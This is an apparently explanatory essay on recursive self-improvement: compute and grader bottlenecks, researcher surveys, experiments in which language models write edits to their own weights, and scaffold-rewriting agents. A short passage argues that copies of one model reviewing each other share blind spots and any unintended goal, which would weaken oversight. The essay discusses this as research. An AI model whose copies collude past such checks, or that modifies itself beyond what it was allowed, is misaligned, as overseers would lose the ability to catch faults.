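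Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, found that definitions of "recursive self-improvement" differed so widely that they stopped using it as a technical term. They ask instead how strongly better AI speeds up further AI progress, and whether this feedback is strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. These are probably the right questions for forecasting, but answering them does not show whether a model is editing itself or training a successor, which an overseer needs to know to decide what to inspect.

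One reply to Lermen is that self-rewriting is a special case of automated research. An AI that studies its own weights, forms a hypothesis about them, edits a copy and tests the result is doing AI research on itself. The classification by Chen and colleagues supports this reply, since their category for automated research extends, in the limit, to systems that optimise the methods of self-modification. The reply is correct, but it can make the case for automated research look stronger than it is. If every possible way of improving an AI counts as research, then automated research is bound to be the decisive loop, and Yudkowsky could agree. The claim is substantive only if it means that ordinary research, done from outside on models that nobody can interpret, is enough to produce rapid improvement.

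Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the research process is recursive only if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. Using more AI in research isn't enough to meet that condition, because a model that is better at poetry, for example, may be no better at research.

### A pipeline staffed by copies of one model

The hardest case for Drexler's account is a company that gives every job to the same model. Suppose copies of model A choose the ideas, write the code, build the environments, watch the training run and grade the result. The run starts from A's weights and produces model B, and when it ends, copies of B take over all the jobs. No single program has rewritten itself, but every decision came from A's weights, and every decision in the next round will come from weights that copies of A arranged to change. The whole pipeline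 can therefore look like a single self.

This arrangement is plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes over the research. A company that has just trained a leading model has obvious reasons to use copies of it as the additional workers.

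Forum participants have raised the same doubt. In *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, one asks how an AI that creates a new version of itself differs from one that creates a successor. The reply is that only the first keeps all its memories and goals, but this does not settle the case of a run that starts from A's weights. A commenter on *Introspective RSI vs Extrospective RSI* brings up *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, in which a system called Agent-4 studies interpretability until it can understand its own cognition and create Agent-5. Agent-4 studies itself and builds its successor as part of the same project.

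If the company replaced A's copies with a rival's model of equal skill, the pipeline would carry on much as before, with the same experiments, environments and weeks of training, because nothing in it depended on the workers being related to the product. A seed AI that improved itself through some privileged view of its own thinking could not hand the job to another model of equal skill. So Drexler's claim about the mechanism still holds despite the objection, because calling the pipeline a self gives it no new insight into its weights and does not shorten the training run.

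Drexler's reassurance about safety is weaker. He expected a services model to be easier to control partly because independent systems could compete, review one another's proposals and look for faults, and he wrote that diversity among AI systems is essential for such checks. Copies of one model are not independent. If A has a blind spot, the copy that writes the scoring code and the copy that reviews it are both likely to have it, and if A has acquired a goal its makers did not intend, the other copies have it too. Drexler acknowledged some of this when he wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warned that tightly coupled research components might produce dangerous, unintended agent-like behaviour. In a footnote to the later essay, he judges that the efforts to stop today's varied ecosystem from collapsing into a single opaque system are "probably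 adequate". That is a judgment about what companies will choose to do, and his argument about tasks does not guarantee it.

Relying on copies of one model may also make the research worse. Salvaggio points out that today's agents are many instances with the same training, and argues that a closed loop of them will converge on similar tasks, like a microphone picking up its own speaker. A thousand copies that all favour the same hypothesis explore little more than one copy does. A company can counter this by giving the copies different instructions, tools and data, or by using other developers' models, which would restore some of the independent checking that Drexler wanted. But using a rival's model would expose the company's most valuable research to that rival's system, which many companies would refuse to allow.

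## The view that neither loop runs away on its own

Sceptics can accept that AI systems write code and run experiments, and that they will do more of both, but they doubt that each gain leads to another of comparable size. If the first improvement makes a system 50% better at research, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, with each later gain half the size of the one before, the system will keep improving for ever but never become two and a half times as good as it was at the start.

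A system that edits itself needs a reliable way to tell whether it has got better. An automated laboratory needs that too, along with chips, time for training runs, and good judgement about what to study.

### Why a self-editing system needs an outside grader

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide self-improvement, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. In the papers they surveyed, models improved more with higher-ranked signals. Models that train on their own answers get better at code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, and tend to get worse where nothing can check it. Without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

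Self-grading can go astray. Suppose a model writes essays, grades them, and trains on those it grades highest. If it slightly overrates confident prose, its next essays will be more confident. The retrained model then does the grading and may overrate confident prose even more, and nothing in the loop corrects the bias. EURISKO's self-crediting rule, H59, exploited the same weakness.

There is also a mathematical limit on verifying improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a checker that compares a program with a proposed replacement and always answers yes or no. The paper proves that, for programs expressive enough to refer to themselves, no computable checker of this kind can approve every real improvement and nothing else. The proof builds a replacement that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if approved and well if rejected, so either answer is wrong.

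Despite this theorem, a checker can avoid every false approval if it is allowed to miss some improvements, as the Gödel machine's checker does. The theorem applies as much to a company's automatic tests as to a model grading itself, so the reason to prefer outside graders comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

An outside test can also mislead if the system uses it too often. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 test problems, and it tries 100 edits that have no effect. The luckiest edit will probably score 80 or more, and the agent will keep it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) therefore checks whether each published loop's headline gain was measured on the same tasks used to select the changes. It also checks whether the researchers tried a control, such as shuffled feedback, and how many times they reran the whole loop.

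The best reply is that people and AI systems can build more graders. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) finds that over two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed rely on a target that a machine can check. Across 22 domains, whether a loop exists depends on whether a machine can check the work, not on how good models are at it. In five of those domains, models are already competent and only the check is missing. A runaway process would also need a grader only for AI research, parts of which are easy to score, such as the speed of a training program.

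In 2026, AI became able to do more kinds of work with a good grader, most obviously in mathematics, but it still needs one. In their September survey, Wu and colleagues found that some systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

### More workers sharing the same chips

An automated laboratory could soon have far more workers than experiments to give them. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. Suppose research output depends equally on labour L and experiment compute K, and both start at 1. If the two are poor substitutes, output might follow the first formula below, and if they are good substitutes, the second:

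output = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

output = ((√K + √L) / 2)²

If labour increases 1,000-fold and compute stays fixed, output rises from 1 to just under 2 in the first formula, and no amount of further labour will bring it to 2. In the second formula, output rises to about 266. The formulas differ in what economists call the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. When the elasticity is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops the process.

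In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58 and supports the optimists. But larger models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

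The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

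AI might get round the shortage by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests with the resources needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether growth becomes explosive. To change that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

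*Rehearse* (2026) tries a related method, in which a judge looks up how similar changes to a training program turned out before, ranks the proposed changes, and gives only the most promising one a training run. The paper uses the term "confidence cliff" for a problem with such loops, whose judgement of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as successes accumulate. Better selection can save a lot of compute, but it reintroduces the grader problem in another form.

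Small experiments also miss some of what matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale, at about 2.5 times a year, than at small scale, at 1.5 times. They illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until T rises as well. The paper also offers a less pessimistic reading of the evidence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making runs larger, and with a fixed supply of chips they might look for other kinds.

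The time needed for a large training run also limits the speedup. If a generation takes four months of research and two months of training, infinitely fast research cuts the total from six months to two, a threefold speedup. AI workers can shorten the run by making training more efficient, but the published gains so far are small. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Companies have also tended to use such savings for bigger runs.

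These limits barely affect an agent that edits its scaffold, since it can test an edit by running a few tasks, without a training run. A model that updates its own weights is an intermediate case, because small updates take little compute but large ones begin to resemble ordinary training.

### Choosing what to study

Chips and time would matter less if every experiment were well chosen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026), by a group from Princeton and other institutions, tested frontier agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. Salvaggio emphasises that the agents did not use feedback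 or start again when an approach had plainly failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have already answered a question themselves may judge a different approach too harshly. The result is still informative because it separates the skills. A shortage of engineers would no longer have held up either project.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes another experiment, in which agents picked their own questions and produced five finished papers. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard for a workshop but below that for a main conference, and gave them low scores for novelty. Nobody had calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so the scores are only weak evidence that the papers lacked novelty.

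Cunningham and colleagues report evidence more favourable to AI, from a comparison inside Anthropic between human researchers' decisions and Claude's. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This weakens the claim that AI lacks research judgement. But deciding what to do next in a project is easier to assess than deciding which project is worth starting. Chen and colleagues similarly divide setting a direction into checking ideas, which better graders would help with, and choosing which ideas are worth checking.

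### When ideas get harder to find

Even a laboratory with excellent judgement may need more and more research effort to make each discovery. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across several industries. It found that keeping computer chip density doubling at its regular pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The same pattern appeared in every area it examined, although MIT Sloan notes that cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining.

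Progress can continue despite this finding. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. An AI loop could also sustain progress if better AI increased research effort faster than the problems got harder. Economists summarise how quickly the problems get harder in a single parameter for diminishing returns. Human-run AI research has relied on very fast growth in its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. A loop that had to run on a fixed stock of chips would lose much of that growth in inputs.

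They also make a rough estimate of whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. The middle one would then have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point. To see how close AI has come, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. The index rose 16 points over roughly the same period, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so the gain was about 9% per point. They think fourfold is an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably lower.

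However, the average could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If productivity grew by a third over the first eight points and then tripled over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% a point, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The estimate therefore supports the sceptics' view of the past two years, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two.

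AI may also run out of easy things to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of chip code that runs at 50% efficiency, which can get at most twice as fast. They expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to measure and then has to wait for progress on the rest.

### Co-improvement

If AI is good at carrying out research but weaker at directing it, the obvious plan is to keep people involved. Weston and Foerster (2025), researchers at Meta, argue for making this the goal in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to train and test AI specifically for research collaboration, from choosing problems to analysing errors, just as developers already train it for coding.

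They claim that this would be faster and safer than removing people. They argue that it would be faster because major advances have needed new data and new methods together, such as the ImageNet picture collection and the AlexNet network, and people found these pairs only after many dead ends. Since people and AI have different strengths, a joint team should find the next pair sooner. They argue that it would be safer because people who take part at each step have more chances to notice a badly specified goal and change course.

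The speed argument fits the NeurIPS experiment well, since a human partner could have told the agents to abandon a failing approach. But it will probably stop holding. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and once it does, waiting for a person's opinion will slow the work. The safety argument would still hold because it doesn't depend on who is faster, but companies would have to accept a delay to get the benefit. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues, whose study follows, expected companies to refuse: "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means."

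### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including eleven current or former staff of frontier AI companies and nine academics. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research. The other two disliked the term.

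In 16 of the interviews, participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. They cited compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is the grader problem again. Yet only two people clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks.

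The numbers apply only to these 25 people, not to AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. One author devised the themes alone, and an AI model sorted some of the answers. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have seen progress up close, but people who already expect automation are also more likely to join these companies, which have investors to impress.

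The day-and-a-half workshop that Toner and colleagues held in July 2025 helps to explain why such people disagree. The participants, who came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, had different pictures of research in mind. In one, AI takes over a growing share of the work and each gain speeds up the next, until progress explodes. In the second, progress starts the same way but fizzles out because research yields too little for the effort. In the third, which some participants expected, the tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace, as with the training run above; engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the last, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

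Participants agreed that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about whether the tasks AI had already learned were typical of the rest. Someone who thinks they were typical will expect AI to learn the remaining tasks in turn, while someone who thinks AI learned the early tasks first because they are easy to specify and score will expect progress to stall. Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that excelled at AI research would be good at much else, or would need large amounts of new data and slow trial and error in each field.

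Toner and colleagues warned that new evidence might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away results it didn't expect. This happened when METR recently found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Some commentators shortened their forecasts, while Salvaggio objected that the measurements rely on tasks with checkable answers. One of the workshop's suggested indicators addresses the dispute more directly by tracking whether human researchers, as AI takes over their old tasks, keep finding new ones that it can't do.

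## Models that edit their own weights

Even when a language model writes its own training data, a separate training program normally computes the new weights. In November 2026, two research groups removed that program and each had a model write its new weights directly. Both models became somewhat better at mathematics. Neither group has shown that the edited model is better at editing, which recursive self-improvement requires.

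### SEAL, where training makes the change

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, the best-known earlier system. When SEAL's model is given a new passage, it writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. Gradient descent, the ordinary training method, then adjusts the weights so that the model learns those statements. Afterwards, the model must answer questions about the passage without seeing it.

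A second loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each one and tests the copy. The program then trains the model to write more self-edits like the most successful ones. After two rounds, a model with 7 billion weights answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, up from 39.7% with the self-edits it wrote before the first round. It scored 33.5% when trained on the passage alone and 46.3% when trained on statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

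In another experiment, a smaller model chose training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its choices led to a correct solution, up from 20% before practice. The researchers tested it on only eight puzzles, which they had picked because the model could solve them with a good choice of settings.

SEAL gives the model limited control over its weights. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) explains that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, but that SEAL allows only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure uses to update the weights. The changes also interfere with one another, and when the model learned a series of passages, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

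The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% shows that changing a model's weights can make it better at writing self-edits. This improvement came from the second loop, which people designed, not from what the model learned from the passages.

### A session without training

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let four open Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, edit themselves. They began each session by telling the model that the weights were its own and asking it to become better at competition mathematics by changing them directly. The model also received its graded answers to 256 practice problems. These showed how many answers were wrong and how many were unfinished because the model ran out of tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes.

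At each turn, the model either writes Python code, which can read and replace weights, or requests a run of the network. It may make 20 runs and execute 200 pieces of code within a few hours. In a run, the network can answer practice problems or return its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The model itself runs on weights that stay fixed for the whole session, and its edits affect only the runs it requests.

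The Python session turns gradients off and blocks any code that tries to calculate them or start a training procedure, so every new weight value comes from code the model wrote. It also blocks edits to the network's input table and output layer, and edits that only multiply a whole matrix by one number, since these would act like changing how randomly the model picks its words.

To find out whether an edit helps, the model can request a paired test. Models choose their words partly at random, so two sets of answers differ even when nothing has changed. In a paired test, the edited and unedited versions therefore answer the same problems with the same random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices. For each problem, the test subtracts the unedited version's share of correct answers from the edited version's. It then averages the differences and reports a margin of error. In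 one test, each version answered 39 problems three times, giving 117 pairs of answers. Only the edited version was right in 14 pairs and only the unedited version in 4, a gain of 8.5 percentage points.

### The arithmetic of one edit

The edit in that test came from a session in which the 27-billion-weight model could use at most 4,096 tokens per practice answer. In the initial diagnosis, 80.5% of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but went on too long.

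It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and began by editing late layers, where the two differed most. Its tests showed that these edits mostly did harm. It then tried layer 8 of 64. There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, subtracted the first average from the second, and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting direction, u, points from "finished" towards "unfinished". Finally it changed the two matrices through which layer 8 writes its output, replacing each matrix W as follows:

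new W = W − α u uᵀ W

Here uᵀ is u written as a row instead of a column, and α is the strength of the edit, which the model set to 0.05. The edit shrinks the layer's output along u by 5% and leaves the rest unchanged.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the average is (1, 2) for finished answers and (4, 6) for unfinished ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then:

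uᵀW = 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.8 × (1, 3) = (2, 3)

u uᵀW has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4)

new W has the rows (1.94, 0.91) and (0.92, 2.88)

For the input (1, 2), the old matrix gives the output (4, 7) and the new one gives (3.76, 6.68). The part of the output along u falls by 5%, from 8 to 7.6, and the part at right angles to u stays at −1. This is a rank-one edit, because every row of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of the row (2, 3). With such an edit, a model can change a matrix with millions of weights by choosing only a direction and a strength.

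Fan and colleagues then tested this edit on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain is small, and an edit with no effect would do at least this well about 4% of the time.

### Eight sessions, three submitted edits

The larger gains came from a second version of the experiment, in which the model could compare up to four edits in one run. The software set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see, and tested an edit once on 256 of these before the model could submit it. After seeing the result, the model either submitted the edit or withdrew. Fan and colleagues ran eight such sessions with the 27-billion-weight model, changing only the random seed.

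| Session | Edit the model kept | Decision | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Gain on 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | Submitted | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | One direction in layer 63, with α = 5 | Submitted | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3 | None | Withdrew | – | – |
| 4 | None | Withdrew | – | – |
| 5 | Decay rate raised in layer 62 | Withdrew | 0.2 | – |
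| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers | Withdrew | 0.2 | – |
| 7 | None | Withdrew | – | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | Submitted | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The time-step bias and the decay rate are settings in the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. Both affect how quickly that summary fades. Session 2 used the rank-one formula with α = 5, which reverses the chosen direction and makes it four times as strong instead of weakening it.

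The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are much too large to be luck, but the gain in session 1 could easily be zero. The check on reserved problems was poor at separating real gains from luck, since it gave 2.5 points to both the edit that did almost nothing and the best edit. One likely reason is that the check cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and finally 63.8%. Every session started again from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before, so the model was not building on its own improvements. The steady rise could be due to chance, since three unequal results arriving in random order will be in rising order one time in six.

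### What the best edit changed

The edit that raised accuracy by 6.6 points added 0.5 to one setting throughout all 48 linear-attention layers. It also cut the share of answers that ran out of tokens from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point fall is about the size of the accuracy gain, so the edit probably helped mainly by letting the model finish answers it could already work out. On one of the unseen problems, the original model repeated a single sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model finished its answer. The edit is useful, but it achieves much less than learning new mathematics or finding a better way to think would.

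A simpler way to deal with unfinished answers is budget forcing, in which software cuts off a model's thinking shortly before the limit and asks for an answer. *Keel* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the following day, compared this method with edits that GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of small vision-language models with the same fault. On the model with 2 billion weights, budget forcing alone gained 6.2 points, and combining it with the weight edit gained 7.1. The 27-billion-weight experiments include no such comparison, so budget forcing might have achieved much of the 6.6-point gain there. The edit would still have the advantage of ending answers sooner, which takes less computation.

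It is also unclear how well the model understood what it was changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that a model may find a helpful edit through search rather than understanding. The layer-8 edit seems to involve both, since the model measured a difference in its hidden states but found where to act on it only after many failed tests. The eight later sessions look more like search, because a model that understood its own fault well would be unlikely to change the running summary's fade rate in both directions. In session 5 the model kept an edit that made the summary fade faster, in session 6 one that made it fade more slowly, and in session 8 one that made it fade faster again.

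However, the model did more than follow the researchers' hints. Its toolkit included a ready-made function for the rank-one edit, but the best edit did not use that formula.

### The damaged copy and the smaller models

An edit can fail because the model is a poor editor or because its weights contain no fault that a simple edit could fix. To separate these possibilities, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of each model. For the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with strong random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 unseen problems. They told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupt.

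The model first edited the earliest layers, which didn't work. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the matrix's median weight. The largest was 1,397 times the median in the damaged matrix, and no more than about 162 times the median in the others it checked. The model wrote a rule that reduced every weight beyond 15 times the median to that bound, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Although the model had tested the repair only on text, accuracy across six image benchmarks also rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% before the damage.

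This is good evidence that the model can locate a fault and act on it, but the fault was easy to find. Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise first, and it left the model about as accurate as before. Noise strong enough to break the model also stood out in a simple comparison of sizes. The model was worse at judging how much to change. Its change to the damaged matrix alone would have restored 55.0%, but its 19 needless changes lowered the result by 22 points. The model was also running on undamaged weights while it made the repair, not on the damaged weights it was fixing.

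The smaller models all failed, both on their own weights and on damaged copies. Nine in ten pieces of code from the 2-billion-weight model produced errors. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the edited version solved nothing while the original solved 40% to 50%, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 sets of weights, and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss. It then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

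Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. They ran only one complete session at each smaller size on the model's own weights, and the largest model withdrew from most of its sessions too, so the results can't show at what size the ability appears. The smaller models' failures are more informative. They lacked the ability to run a sensible experiment and act on its result, which an AI researcher working on another model also needs.

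Other work suggests that one model can edit another's weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which a large model edited a small one, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit changed 131,072 of its 0.8 billion weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such edits do not yet work reliably. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading AI agents on 42 tasks in reading and editing weights. The agents could write working weights for small control networks without running them, but could not yet patch language models. Because one session may produce a good edit or none at all, *Keel* runs several editors independently and keeps the edit that scores best on questions none of them has seen.

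### SELFWRITE, where the edited model goes next

Zhang and Li (2026) built SELFWRITE, a system that feeds one edit into the next, which the sessions of Fan and colleagues never did. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, they started with Qwen3.8-27B and ran five generations on mathematics problems.

In each generation, the current model answers 500 new problems four times each. Eight separate sessions of the same model then study those answers, inspect the weights and write one candidate edit each, again with no training or gradients. An edit may change each matrix by at most 10% of its overall size. The software grades every candidate once on a gate set of 500 problems that the model never sees. If any candidate beats the current model on this set, the software merges the best one into the weights, and the merged model writes the next generation's candidates.

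Over the five generations, the score on the gate set rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with successive gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. On 500 other problems not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The share of these problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts rose from 82.6% to 84.8%, an increase of 11 problems.

The 0.1-point gain in the third generation amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000 (500 problems with four answers each). The gate gains are also probably too high, because the software picks the best of eight candidates on the same problems each time, so a candidate can win partly by luck. Each later winner has to beat the earlier lucky scores, which would also tend to make the first gain large and later ones smaller.

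The held-out test does not have this problem, so its gain of 1.45 points is the best evidence that the edits helped. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for it. Fan and colleagues used nearly as many problems and twice as many answers to each, and their 0.5-point gain had a margin of about 1.4 points either way. If SELFWRITE's margin is similar, its gain is probably real but could be close to zero.

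The model's prompt also included a suggested type of edit, which contrasts a layer's activity on right and wrong answers and then projects the difference out of the weights, using the same formula as the layer-8 edit. Zhang and Li print an illustrative program of this type but do not describe the four edits that SELFWRITE accepted. It is therefore hard to say whether the model discovered anything or mostly tuned the layers and strengths in a method that people had given it.

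### Does an edited model edit better?

By the stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, the edits must make the model better at producing further edits. To test for this, researchers would hold the target fixed and change only the editor:

editing advantage = gain when the edited model writes the next edit − gain when the original model writes it

Both editors would work on the same edited weights, with the same tools, time and information. If they perform equally well, repeated editing may still produce gains for a while, but editing skill is not improving.

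Neither November paper measures this difference. Fan and colleagues had the original model write every edit and left further rounds by an edited model to future work. In SELFWRITE, an edited model wrote the later edits, and Zhang and Li conclude that it "remains an effective editor". The fourth generation's gain of 0.7 points gives that some support, though the fifth produced no gain. But remaining effective is a weaker claim than becoming more effective, and the gains did not grow.

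Even growing gains would not have settled the question, because later editors in SELFWRITE, whatever their weights, could read the best programs from earlier generations and see how every past candidate had scored on the gate set. The original model might have done just as well with the same information. Zhang and Li did not run that comparison, although it looks feasible, since a model with one set of weights already edited a different set in Fan and colleagues' repair experiment. Because sessions vary so much, a fair comparison would need many of them for each editor.

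There is also direct evidence that an editor can produce successive gains without improving itself. In *Keel*, GPT-6 Astra repaired the model with 0.8 billion weights, then improved it further in a second round by changing only six numbers. GPT-6 Astra's own weights did not change between rounds. *WeightCode* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also used a model with frozen weights to edit other networks. The programs that model wrote for an already edited network added a second ability while keeping the first.

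The system that comes closest to becoming a better improver still uses training. In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved research tasks with a team of its own copies, judged the results, and redesigned how the team divided the work. Gradient descent then trained the model on its best attempts, and the updated model took over all three jobs. After two cycles, its score per token of output on four research benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original. Separate tests of redesigning and judging measured whether the model had also become better at improving itself. The trained model found good ways of dividing the work faster, and its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%, although it had trained only on solving tasks.

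So changes to a model's weights can make it better at parts of its own improvement loop. The result does not apply directly to self-editing, because people designed the training procedure and the model redesigned instructions for its copies rather than its weights. But the result makes an editing advantage more plausible than the two November papers do on their own.

Repeated updates can also make a model worse. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, each on a few of its own verified corrections. Each updated model then produced new corrections and was trained again on those. The average score for two of the models barely changed after the first update (up 0.02 points) but was 1.76 points below the starting level after the second. Two others lost more than 3 points after the first update and fell further after the second, and the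 result for the fifth was inconclusive. Of nine runs in which Llama-3.2-3B improved at first, seven ended below where they had started.

These models were small and the training was harsh, with each update showing the model just two corrections 400 times in all. Dutta and colleagues could not identify the cause of the decline, though some of the loss came from badly formatted answers. SELFWRITE's larger model showed no such decline, but its software rejected any edit that failed to raise the gate score. In the one generation where no candidate passed, a loop that had to accept one would have merged an edit that had no effect or made the model worse.

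## Agents that rewrite the code around a fixed model

An agent can edit its scaffold far more easily than a model can edit its weights. The scaffold is ordinary code, which today's models write well, and a bad edit usually shows up within hours as a crash or a lower score. Scaffold editing falls between self-modification and automated AI research because the agent changes its own running code but finds good changes much as a laboratory does, by trying ideas and comparing results.

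### What replaced proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required a proof before rewriting itself. Later systems built on language models each replaced that requirement with something different.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used average scores. They began with a short program, the improver, which takes some code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the best. The improver is itself code, so they ran it on itself. They scored an improver I by how well other programs did once I had worked on them:

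score of I = average over tasks of u(I(s))

The improver takes a starting solution to a task and produces an improved one, which is then scored. With GPT-4, scores on new problems rose over the first few rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral they fell. One improver developed on a single puzzle also beat the original improver on five other tasks, raising the score on the logic problem 3-SAT from 21.2% to 75.1%. Zelikman and colleagues described the result as "not full recursive self-improvement" because the model never changed.

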